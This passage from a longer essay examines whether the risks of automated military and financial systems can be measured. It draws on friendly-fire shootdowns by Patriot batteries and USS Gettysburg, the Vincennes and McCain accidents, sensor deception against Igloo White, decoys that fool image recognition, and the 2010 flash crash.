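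He does not conclude that the Army should abolish the automatic mode. People cannot direct each shot against a large salvo of missiles, and an operator who interferes too much could let some through. In 2003 the Patriots successfully engaged eight of the nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and probably the ninth. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. That sharply reduced the danger to aircraft, but a battery facing a ballistic missile often has too little time to ask. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that the Patriots had to stop.

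### USS Gettysburg

The Navy had a similar accident on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two returning F/A-18s for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both. The Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against missiles and drones launched by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The crew of one jet ejected before the missile hit, and the other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet.

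Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes what the Navy's investigation found. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had failed for about three hours that evening, and the ship's identification equipment had been faulty for weeks. The cruiser's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the system had tagged the two jets as "unknown". A military lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly markings on a supposed missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The group's watch officer then did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. A faster order might not have saved the first jet, because both missiles left the ship within about a minute, but the cruiser had also targeted a third jet.

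New watch officers had taken over while the jets were returning and did not know that the identification system was faulty, according to The Washington Times (2025). TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the radar aircraft overhead also had problems, and that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land. The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

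These faults would have multiplied the risk, even if no one could have measured it. Suppose a ship has four independent checks on whether a target is friendly, and each misses one mistake in ten. All four would miss one mistake in 10,000. If each check deteriorates until it misses half, all four would miss one in 16, which is 625 times as many. An officer who looked at only one check would see a fivefold increase. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the carrier group. The people on watch also failed to adjust for faults the Navy already knew about, because they believed the equipment was working.

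Unlike the Patriots over Iraq, the Gettysburg fired because its captain decided to. The investigators held that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him, but they also listed the equipment failures and poor training that left him with a confused picture. The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions the lack of joint training, backup and cohesion but not the faulty identification system. This omission matters because a Navy officer told reporters that the software problem behind the fault existed "across the board". Over 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting, and the crew of any ship with the fault could have made a similar mistake.

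### Kuwait in 2026

Friendly fire caused most of the F-15E losses that the US had reported by May 2026 in its war with Iran. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three of the fighters on 2 March, CENTCOM announced that day in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists one more F-15E, shot down in combat over Iran in April.

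*Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem*, an article on the Czech news site Aktuálně.cz, reports that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot might have shot down all three aircraft, citing the Wall Street Journal's sources. The "air defences" may therefore not have been missile batteries on the ground. Investigators were asking whether the identification signals had worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the Americans' planned routes, and whether the two forces could communicate. No official findings appear to have been published. If the report about the pilot is right, we can learn little about automated weapons from this case, though it would show that crowded skies and poor identification can cause the same mistake without them.

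The Kuwaitis also had reason to fear letting a real attack through. About 21 hours earlier, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. An Army report found that radar had not detected it and no alarm had sounded, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Crews who have just seen a drone get through will probably accept weaker evidence before they fire. The rate of friendly fire can therefore rise overnight with no change in the equipment, and a rate measured in a quiet week would not reflect that increase.

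### Whether the lessons of 2003 were applied

The Defense Science Board had asked for reliable identification, better information sharing between systems, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and more control for Patriot's operators. The Army acted on some of this. Hawley reports that it added oversight to firing decisions, accepted that the system could be wrong, and taught crews to question its classifications using cases like those of 2003. The Air Force kept its authority over Patriot shots. But as of 2017 the Army had not lengthened training much, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became expert. Hawley also blames a development process in which lessons from users arrive too late to change the design, an explanation that *Machine Failing* also applies to the 2003 shootdowns.

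Identification improved less than the Board had hoped. By 2024 the Gettysburg was using a newer identification mode, Mode 5, but the ship's systems sometimes failed to display the replies or match them with other tracking data. After losing the jet, the Navy spent over $55 million correcting software faults in its ships' combat systems and started 15 training initiatives. The Board had described nearly the same combination of faults in the Army's Patriot system almost 20 years earlier.

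These cases do not show whether friendly fire has become more or less common per flight, because nobody has published comparable counts of flights and near misses for each war. The armed forces could collect much of that information without waiting for another shootdown. Hawley writes that crews testing new Patriot software still make mistakes like those of 2003, especially when a test departs from its script and they face something they have not practised. If the Army included many such surprises in its tests and counted the crews' errors, it could estimate how often crews fail to catch the system's mistakes, at least for the surprises its testers had thought of.

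## USS Vincennes and USS John S. McCain

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten of its sailors died. In both cases the ship's computers did what their specifications required, and investigators at first attributed the mistakes to the crews. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that the causes of both accidents lay in how the US Navy had bought its software years earlier. If he is right, somebody could have found and corrected those causes in time, which makes it less clear what calling the risk emergent adds.

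### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The Vincennes was in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War, when American warships were protecting merchant shipping. It carried Aegis, a combat system whose radar and computers track aircraft and guide missiles. An Iraqi aircraft had hit an American frigate by mistake the year before, and commanders had since told captains that they did not have to wait to be fired on. Intelligence reports warned of an Iranian attack around 4 July. Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the air force.

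The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) reconstructs the shootdown from the Vincennes' data tapes and its crew's testimony. The ship opened fire on Iranian gunboats at 6:43 a.m. GMT. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 6:47, 27 minutes late, and climbed towards the ship.

The airliner's transponder answered the ship's identification queries in Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use. But an operator on the Vincennes also saw a reply in Mode II, which only military aircraft use, with a code the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. That reply probably came from another aircraft. When the operator selected the airliner on his console, the area from which he received replies did not move with it. He left the airliner selected for about 90 seconds, so he was still receiving replies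 from Bandar Abbas, where a military aircraft on the ground may have answered. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried its signal to the ship.

The operator announced a possible F-14. The ship sent repeated warnings on emergency frequencies, but the airliner's pilots were probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to listen. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, throwing books and loose equipment off the desks. Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he waited, and then heard that it was descending towards him. At 6:54 he fired two missiles, which hit the airliner eight miles from the ship.

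| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder reply | Mode III only | A military code used by F-14s |
| Altitude at firing | 12,950 feet and rising | About 7,800 feet and falling |
| Speed | 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Course | Inside the airway, about three miles from its centre | Moving into position to attack |

The investigators concluded that Aegis "functioned as designed". They added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data.

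### Why the crew thought the airliner was descending

The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude. Smaller displays showed the current altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings from different times in their heads or on paper. Rogers relied on an experienced air-warfare adviser, who had one of the smaller displays but passed on reports of a descent without looking at the display. Four crew members believed the aircraft was descending. Investigators could not tell whether the four had reached that conclusion independently or picked it up from one another over the ship's crowded voice circuits.

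The investigators' main explanation was stress. An operator already convinced that he was watching an F-14 may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. They also suggested that he might have read out the falling range as if it were altitude.

Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, thought stress mattered less than the official report claimed, and found support for Rogers's own explanation, which concerns track numbers. Aegis had labelled the airliner 4474. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, was tracking it as 4131. The computer combined the two tracks under 4131, then gave 4474 to a distant American jet. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asked about 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

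The official report denies that a track crossover occurred, but its denial specifically concerns two aircraft sharing the track number 4131. Its timeline contains evidence that the computer had reused a different number, 4474. At about 6:52 an operator selected 4474 for five seconds, and the aircraft it identified was 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Flight 655 never went faster than 385 knots before the missiles hit it, so the speed the crew reported fits the other aircraft much better. The reused number does not explain the F-14 label or the altitude of 7,800 feet, which the investigators matched to the airliner as it fell. Several separate mistakes probably contributed to what the crew believed.

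The captain of the Sides saw the aircraft climbing gradually and correctly judged it to be an airliner. He did not tell Rogers because he assumed that the Vincennes's Aegis radar gave Rogers better information.

The Navy does not appear to have estimated beforehand how often a crew would mistake an airliner for a fighter, and the figures it had could easily have misled anyone who tried. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. A captain going by that record would expect a challenged aircraft to be military, even though ships mostly challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious and Bandar Abbas had ten civilian departures scheduled for 3 July alone. A useful estimate would have been based on aircraft that took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards a warship, but the investigators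 cite no count of them.

The Navy could have made a better estimate of the crew's own error rate. Congressional auditors who studied Aegis before the shootdown found that crews in sea tests could predict roughly when a threat would appear, its direction and its type. After the shootdown, investigators recommended flying target drones on airliner routes during simulated attacks. If crews had correctly identified the drone as an airliner in all of 59 such drills, that would have supported an error rate below 5 per cent, at least under those conditions. A few mistakes would have given the Navy reason to change the displays or the training.

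The remedies dealt with both people and machines. The investigators asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the defense secretary also expected Aegis operators to take psychological tests of their fitness for combat.

### The McCain's touch screens

Sailors on the McCain steered the ship and controlled its engines from touch screens on the bridge, and could move either control from one station to another. About an hour before the collision, the captain switched the system to a backup manual mode. In that mode, a sailor at one station could take over the steering without the agreement of the sailor at the other.

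The McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. The helmsman was struggling to manage both course and speed, so the captain ordered a second sailor, at a station called the lee helm, to take the throttles. The steering also went to the lee helm by mistake. Professional Mariner puts the transfer at 5:20 a.m., and the ships collided at 5:24.

The investigation was the work of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a civilian agency, which published it as the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019). PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision* reprints its 27 findings, from which the sequence is fairly clear:

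1. The helmsman found that he could not steer and reported a loss of steering, though nothing had broken.
2. The ship needed some right rudder to stay on course. Nobody was now applying it, so the ship began to turn left.
3. The officers ordered the ship to slow down. The controls for the two propellers were not linked, and the lee helmsman slowed only the left one, which made the ship turn left faster.
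4. Sailors at an emergency steering position in the stern took over, but briefly turned the rudders left before correcting them.

Pressing an emergency button on the bridge would have restored control, and the NTSB thought this would probably have prevented the collision. The written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between stations, the crew's training had not ensured they could do it, and the sailors on the bridge were acutely fatigued. The NTSB also found that the design of the touch screens had made the crew's errors more likely.

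This was an emergent accident in the sense defined earlier. The rudders, engines and screens all worked, and in open water the mistaken transfer would probably have been harmless. It became dangerous in combination with unlinked throttles, a tired crew and a nearby tanker.

The hazard was known, however. Crews told Navy investigators that they regularly disabled the touch screens to avoid changing the rudder by accident, and that they ignored fault warnings because the displays were hard to read. The programme that modernised the bridge had not consulted the Navy's own experts in how people use equipment. When the Navy surveyed crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, and in 2019 the Navy announced that it would bring back physical throttles.

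### Ding's explanation

Ding calls his account "software development lifecycle theory." He describes three ways in which the "waterfall" method of writing software in fixed stages leads to accidents.

The first is a confusing interface. Hawley told Ding about an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. The second is that developers don't learn how operators will use the system, so they miss faults that only appear in that use, like the Patriot clock that drifted during long runs. The third is that operators find a fault too late for anyone to change the design at a reasonable cost.

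Aegis is his most detailed example. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Jaffe told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss over this. The company refused, partly because the Navy had not asked for it. According to Jaffe, the Navy reviewed the written requirements in one meeting of a few hours. In August 1988 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe, recommended that the Navy look into displaying "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

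This is good evidence that someone had identified the problem long before it mattered. It is weaker evidence for Ding's diagnosis, because Jaffe was an experienced user who spoke up early and his managers still overruled him. They had some reasonable objections, which Ding reports: the screen had little space, more information might overload the operator, and the radar did not measure height precisely enough to give a reliable rate of change. Letting users speak earlier will not help much unless they also have some power over the design.

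Ding compares his theory with normal accident theory and the high reliability school, which he says mostly study what happens after an armed force has fielded a system and so leave out contractors and procurement officials. He argues that designers could have foreseen the problem with the reused track number and added an alert, although it looks like one of Perrow's unexpected interactions. High reliability theorists would look at the crews. One senior officer on the Vincennes was reportedly so uncomfortable with computers that he used his screen to hold sticky notes. However, the large screens did not show altitude, and better training would not have changed that.

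The McCain collision is a particular problem for the high reliability school, which values experienced operators who can depart from the usual procedure. The captain had come to prefer the backup mode partly because he did not understand some of the automatic functions, and using it removed a safeguard.

The NTSB weighed the causes differently from Ding. WorkBoat's *NTSB releases report on Navy destroyer John S McCain* gives the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. Maritime Professional's *NTSB Weighs in on McCain Collision* reports that one recommendation was to instruct destroyer crews with this system to stay in the computer-assisted steering modes except in an emergency. The Navy could have given that order years earlier without changing any software. Procurement was therefore one cause of the collision, as Ding argues,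 but the Navy could have prevented it without reforming procurement.

### Kessel Run and the Kabul airlift

As a contrasting success, Ding uses the August 2021 airlift from Kabul, in which the United States and its allies flew out more than 120,000 people in 17 days. The US Air Force scheduled the flights with a planning tool from Kessel Run, the Air Force's own software organisation, which develops programs in short cycles and has users try each version. Kessel Run had taken over from a Lockheed Martin programme that had hardly involved users even ten years after the Air Force set its requirements.

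The tool was not designed for so many flights, and it began to fail intermittently. Within 12 hours the programmers had made several fixes, which they first tested on a separate copy. Meanwhile, liaison officers asked the flight planners what they needed. Kessel Run's former head told Ding that such a quick repair would have been impossible if users had first seen the software as a finished product.

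This is reasonable evidence that close contact with users speeds up repairs, but it is much weaker evidence about accident rates. Even if software caused no accidents in the operation's 2,627 flights, the testing formula from the missile-defence debate rules out only accident rates above about one in 880 flights. An airlift planned with much worse software could easily have had the same record. The consequences of a mistake were also different. As Ding acknowledges, a planning error might have left an aircraft without a tanker to refuel it and forced it to land in the wrong country, whereas a mistake on an Aegis cruiser can destroy an airliner within seconds.

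Kessel Run's method also makes a system's failure rate harder to establish, because the programmers keep changing the software that analysts would have to measure. These frequent revisions may well make the system safer, even if its failure rate is unknown.

### Emergent, or only unexamined?

Ding's cases are evidence against one of the three claims people make when they call a risk emergent, that nobody foresaw the hazard. Jaffe foresaw the trouble with altitude, and sailors on the Navy's ships worked around their touch screens every day. The cases are consistent with another of the claims, that the hazard lay in interactions. On the Vincennes, a display without a rate of climb became deadly only in combination with a stray transponder reply, a late flight and a gunfight. The McCain accident was emergent, but it was also unexamined, since designers could have watched sailors in a simulator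 move the controls between stations while the ship slowed down and seen what went wrong.

The third claim is that nobody can give the risk a number. Tracing an accident's cause does not settle this, and causes also look much plainer after an accident than before it. General George Crist, who reviewed the Vincennes investigation, wrote that "in hindsight" Captain Rogers had weakened a check by moving his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him and leaving a less experienced one in the old post, but Crist thought Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen this.

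People have also traced the shootdown to different causes. The Navy's doctors emphasised stress, Dotterway the failure to tell two aircraft apart, and Sagan the rules of engagement that made captains quick to fire. Ding emphasises procurement. All of them may be right, but an engineer in 1980 would have had to choose among these possibilities and many others that never caused an accident.

Ding is aware of the problem, and he relies on the congressional audit partly because the auditors did their interviews between September 1987 and March 1988, before the shootdown could influence them. Jaffe's account is more vulnerable because Ding interviewed him in 2023, nearly 50 years after the argument. The warnings people remember are also the ones that proved correct, like Hawley's about Patriot.

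Selecting only cases that ended in accidents is an even bigger problem. Suppose that the armed forces have 100 software systems, that contractors developed 60 of them with little input from users, and that three of the 100 have fatal accidents, all among those 60. Every accident then had the same warning sign, but 57 of the 60 systems with that sign had no accident. Even if the way the systems were developed made no difference, all three accidents would fall among the 60 about one time in five.

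Ding studies three accidents and one success, all American. He chose the accidents partly because other scholars had already used them to illustrate the rival theories, which makes them a fair test of whether his mechanism operates in cases where others had seen a different one. But like Slayton's examples, they don't include a count of the systems that worked, so they cannot show how much the waterfall method raises the risk. gCaptain notes that the McCain's own bridge system had run for years without a major incident.

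The Navy could have started such a count by logging each transfer of control on the touch screens. If 20 ships each moved control between stations ten times a week, and one transfer in 200 went wrong, the fleet would have recorded about 50 mistaken transfers a year, nearly all of them harmless. An analyst could have used the log to find the fault and estimate how often it occurred, but would still have had to guess in part at the chance that a mistaken transfer would end in a collision. The log would have been useful because the screens worked the same way every day and nobody was trying to cause the sailors' mistakes.

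## Opponents and machines that react: Igloo White and the 2010 flash crash

A log of errors is much less useful when people are trying to cause the errors, as thousands were in southern Laos during the Vietnam War. North Vietnam moved troops and supplies to the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads, footpaths and rivers through Laos. From late 1967 the US Air Force tried to find trucks on the trail with sensors and computers, in a programme code-named Igloo White. Slayton calls the programme "a very expensive failure" and uses it to show how opponents can deceive machines.

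### Sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail

By 1966 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, had decided that bombing North Vietnam was doing little to slow the supplies. He asked the Jasons, a group of university scientists who advised the Pentagon, to study an alternative, and they proposed a barrier of mines and sensors. McNamara told President Johnson that a fortified line in Vietnam and a bombing zone in Laos would together cost about $1 billion. The military never finished the fortified line, but the part in Laos went ahead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes how it worked:

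1. Aircraft dropped sensors in strings of five or six. Seismic sensors stuck in the ground like lawn darts, with an antenna that looked like weeds. Many of the acoustic ones hung in the trees from camouflaged parachutes.
2. A passing convoy set off the sensors one after another, and an aircraft circling overhead relayed the signals to a surveillance centre in Thailand.
3. Computers at the centre matched the signals to a map and gave the convoy's direction and speed.
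4. Analysts predicted where the convoy would be next, and aircraft bombed that area, sometimes within five minutes.

A convoy that took two minutes to travel between two sensors 500 metres apart, for example, was moving at 15 kilometres an hour and would reach a point three kilometres further on in 12 minutes. But thunder, rain and frogs also set off the sensors.

*The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), an official Air Force history, puts the cost of the surveillance equipment at $1.68 billion, plus $450 million for laser-guided bombs and changes to aircraft. The half of the barrier that the Air Force built therefore cost about twice McNamara's estimate for the whole. The book puts running costs at about $200 million a year, which would come to $1 billion over five years, but it also gives their total as at least $2 billion.

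The North Vietnamese learned to counter the sensors. One of their generals said they could tell a sensor drop from a bombing run because the aircraft dived at a shallower angle and the object seemed to fall more slowly. Soldiers could then search for the sensors and destroy them, avoid them or trigger false readings, perhaps with a recording of truck noises. They also drove animals up the trail, and hung buckets of urine in the trees to set off sensors that detected people by smell.

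Nobody appears to have counted how often these tricks worked, and deception was probably not the main reason the programme failed. Nalty puts more weight on jungle cover, North Vietnam's resilience and control over the pace of the fighting, the limits of the technology, and how little the Americans knew about the trail. The sensors could monitor only roads the Americans had already found, and the North Vietnamese built another mile or two every day. They also floated supplies down rivers in drums and watertight bags, which did not set off the sensors. When aircraft dropped magnetic mines into the rivers, the North Vietnamese floated chain-wrapped logs ahead of the cargo to detonate the mines. American fighter-bombers tended to fly home late in the afternoon, when their ground crews changed shifts, so convoys ran in the few hours before the night patrols arrived.

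The Americans adapted too. In 1970 they rearranged the sensors into bands across natural bottlenecks, so that a convoy on a new side road would still have to pass some of them. Their most effective weapon was the AC-130 gunship, whose crews found most of their targets with the aircraft's own sensors.

### Trucks claimed and trucks confirmed

In the dry season of 1970–71, the Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 20,926 trucks. Its own analysts estimated that about 3,375 trucks were operating in southern Laos at any one time. If both figures were right, American aircraft hit the equivalent of the whole fleet about once a month. This is possible, since crews could have counted the same truck again after its driver repaired it. But General William Momyer, a former commander of the Seventh Air Force, which ran the campaign, later said that claims had at times been twice the total number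 of trucks.

Confirming the hits was much harder. The gunships received credit for 12,741 of the trucks, and their crews tried to videotape the attacks. But fires and explosions blinded the cameras. Analysts who studied the tapes could verify no more than half of the reported hits, and a hit did not always destroy a truck.

American intelligence agencies discounted pilots' claims by an arbitrary 75 per cent, which would reduce the season's total to about 5,200. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force historian Eduard Mark later found that the number of trucks North Vietnam imported roughly matched the number the Air Force claimed to have destroyed. The match is weak evidence for the claims, because North Vietnam was also buying trucks for its 1972 invasion of the South.

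American officials disagreed even more about how much of the cargo got through. Nalty reports four estimates.

| Who made the estimate | Period | Share of cargo that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Seventh Air Force, at the time | 1970–71 dry season | 12% |
| General Momyer, some years later | 1970–71 dry season | about 25% |
| Thomas Thayer, a Pentagon analyst | The campaign as a whole | more than two-thirds |
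| General George Keegan, Seventh Air Force intelligence chief | 1968–69 | at least 85% |

The difference in periods can hardly explain a sevenfold range. The Air Force had plenty of data on explosions and sensor signals but very little on what they meant, partly because the United States could not send large numbers of ground troops into neutral Laos to check. General Alton Slay, who ran the Seventh Air Force's operations, doubted that anyone could prove that sensor-directed night attacks had destroyed a single truck.

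### When the threat depends on the defence

Better counting would have shown how well Igloo White worked in one season, but not how well it would work in the next. In their 1966 study, the Jasons had predicted a "battle of the barrier", in which each side kept responding to the other. They warned that North Vietnam would learn to cope with the first version of the barrier after a time that they could not estimate but feared might be short.

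In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox explained why such opponents make risk hard to calculate. The US government uses methods based on the formula in his title to help decide which sites to protect. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss.

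One of Cox's objections is that the formula ignores correlations between the three factors. Suppose a depot is unguarded one night in ten, and thieves try to break in one night in ten. Multiplying these probabilities gives one successful theft every 100 nights. But if the thieves watch the depot and come only when it is unguarded, they succeed once every ten nights. This is the same mistake as treating two pumps in a reactor as independent, except that here the thieves create the dependence on purpose.

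Cox also objects to assigning a probability to an intelligent opponent's actions without considering how the opponent will adapt to the defences. Suppose an enemy has made 90 per cent of its attacks on base A and 10 per cent on base B, and a successful attack on either causes a loss of 100 units. The defender can reduce an attack's chance of success by a total of 60 percentage points, split between the bases in any way.

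| Spending | Chance of success at A | Chance of success at B | Expected loss if the enemy keeps its old habits | Expected loss if the enemy picks the weaker base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% | 77 | 80 |
| All on A | 20% | 50% | 23 | 50 |
| Split to make the bases equal | 35% | 35% | 35 | 35 |

An analyst who trusted the attack record would spend everything on A and expect to lose 23 units per attack. The enemy would then move to B, and the loss would be 50. The record was accurate, but only for an enemy facing the old defences.

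Calculation can still be useful against a thinking opponent. Cox recommends models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence with the least bad outcome. With the figures in the table, the defender would split the money and expect to lose no more than 35 units per attack, without knowing how often the enemy had attacked each base in the past. This method gives an upper limit on the loss from one attack, but it does not forecast how many attacks there will be.

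Game theory can also help a defender become less predictable. In 2007 the police at Los Angeles airport began using a program based on it to randomise their checkpoints and dog patrols. The Air Force could have done something similar over Laos by varying when its aircraft flew home, so that convoy commanders had to guess when the gap would come.

The upper limit holds only for the moves the analyst has listed. A model of trucks on roads would not have included drums floating down a river or logs wrapped in chains. Armed forces look for moves like these with red teams, groups of their own people who play the enemy and try to defeat a system.

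### Decoys against image recognition

Image recognition gives an opponent many more ways to try to fool a system. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016) describes a study of neural networks that generally identified objects about as well as people did. Researchers showed the networks images that looked like static or wavy lines to a person, and the networks identified them as animals or other objects with over 99.6 per cent confidence. Scharre argues that an operator could not easily have predicted these mistakes because they were so unlike the ones people make.

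He gives a more military example in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days using a group of US Marines to train a system to detect people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the system undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree.

More recent evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, where both sides use large numbers of decoys. In 2023 satellite images showed that Russia had covered some of its bombers with car tyres. Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models had difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. None of this evidence gives an error rate for a system in service. The Marines' test had only eight participants, some of whom used the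 same trick, and the engineers could have trained the system on somersaults afterwards.

An average error rate is a poor guide if the enemy can practise against the model. Suppose a new decoy has a 5 per cent chance of fooling the model, and the enemy has obtained a copy of it or a similar one. If the enemy tries 60 different decoys in private, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. The enemy can then use that decoy every time, so the force in the field may face an error rate close to 100 per cent instead of the 5 per cent the developer measured.

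A red team can run the same search first and measure how often it succeeds. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests. That is strong evidence that the screeners would have missed most attempts of that kind, though it does not show how often real attackers try. When a red team fails, the result is weaker evidence that the system is safe, because a real enemy may have more time, more money or a better idea.

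### Thirteen minutes on 6 May 2010

Reactions can also make a system dangerous when nobody is trying to defeat it. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of large companies was down nearly 10 per cent. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

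Investors were already nervous that day about Greece's debts, and there were fewer buyers than usual. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The company had sold that many in one day only once before. That sale, which people partly controlled, took more than five hours, while this one took 20 minutes.

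Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding large positions. At about 2:41 they began to sell what they had bought, often to each other. This increased the trading volume, so the sell program sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Gary Gensler, the CFTC's chairman, called this "hot potato volume" in remarks quoted in Euromoney's *Securities trading*. High volume is normally a sign of plenty of buyers, but hardly any of these buyers wanted to keep the contracts.

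By 2:45:28 the price of the E-mini had fallen more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in it for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Many individual shares kept falling because trading firms had shut down their programs while they checked what was happening. The only bids left for some sell orders were token ones that nobody had expected to be used. TraderPlanet quotes the regulators' finding that over 20,000 trades took place at prices more than 60 per cent away from the shares' values moments before, some at a penny or less and others at up to $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

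A simplified model shows why testing the sell program alone would not have revealed the danger. Let B be the number of contracts that other people trade each minute for their own reasons, and suppose that each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times before somebody keeps it. Then

volume this minute = B + 0.09 × *k* × volume in the previous minute.

If *k* is 2, the volume settles at about 1.2 times B, and the program is harmless. If *k* is 10, the volume climbs towards ten times B. If *k* is above about 11, the volume grows every minute until the order is complete or somebody stops trading. The seller chose the 9 per cent, but *k* depended on how other firms' secret programs behaved that afternoon. The seller could have tested its program on records of calm days and found nothing wrong.

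The regulators' explanation is not the only one. Waddell & Reed, which press reports identified as the seller, said it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading E-minis that day (CNNMoney 2010). In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the market by using a program to place large orders he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the following year. A CFTC official said his conduct was "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance of orders that helped cause the crash. Scharre thinks there were probably several causes, as in Perrow's normal accidents. If Sarao did contribute, the crash also resembled Igloo White in one way, because he profited by feeding false signals to other traders' programs.

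### Damage before a human can intervene

Scharre uses the flash crash to argue that opposing autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict faster than people could stop it. Rival armed forces, like rival trading firms, do not share their algorithms, so neither can test how its weapons will interact with the other's. More predictable weapons would be less likely to cause surprises but easier to exploit. People might formally supervise the weapons and still be too slow to intervene, like an inattentive driver in a self-driving car at motorway speed.

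He defines risk as both the probability and the consequences of losing control. To assess the consequences, he asks how much damage a weapon could do before a person could correct it or it stopped working, which he calls its damage potential. In rough terms,

wrong attacks = weapons with the same fault × attacks per minute × minutes until someone stops them,

up to the limit of their ammunition. Suppose that a faulty weapon attacks once a minute, carries 16 missiles, and takes five minutes to stop. It makes five wrong attacks. Twenty weapons with the same software could make 100, and if they had lost contact with their operators, they could fire all 320 missiles. If an officer had to approve each shot, each weapon might make only one or two wrong attacks before the officer noticed and refused to approve more. Five minutes is not a pessimistic assumption, since the watch officer in the Gettysburg's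 carrier group took almost that long to order a cease-fire.

This measure is useful because it does not require a failure rate. An armed force knows how much ammunition its weapons carry and how far they can travel, and it can measure in exercises how long people take to intervene. It can also reduce the damage potential by limiting any of these. But the measure does not show whether a failure is likely, so it isn't enough to decide whether a weapon's benefits are worth the risk.

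Calculating damage potential is also better suited to friendly fire than to escalation. A weapon's ammunition limits the direct damage it can do, but not how the enemy responds. A single missile fired at a warship by mistake could start a war, and the calculation would count it as one wrong attack.

In some ways war is more dangerous than the stock market. Scharre points out that war has no equivalent of the regulators who can pause a market, so nobody can call "time out". The damage from a missile hitting a ship also can't be reversed the way exchanges could cancel the worst trades of 6 May.

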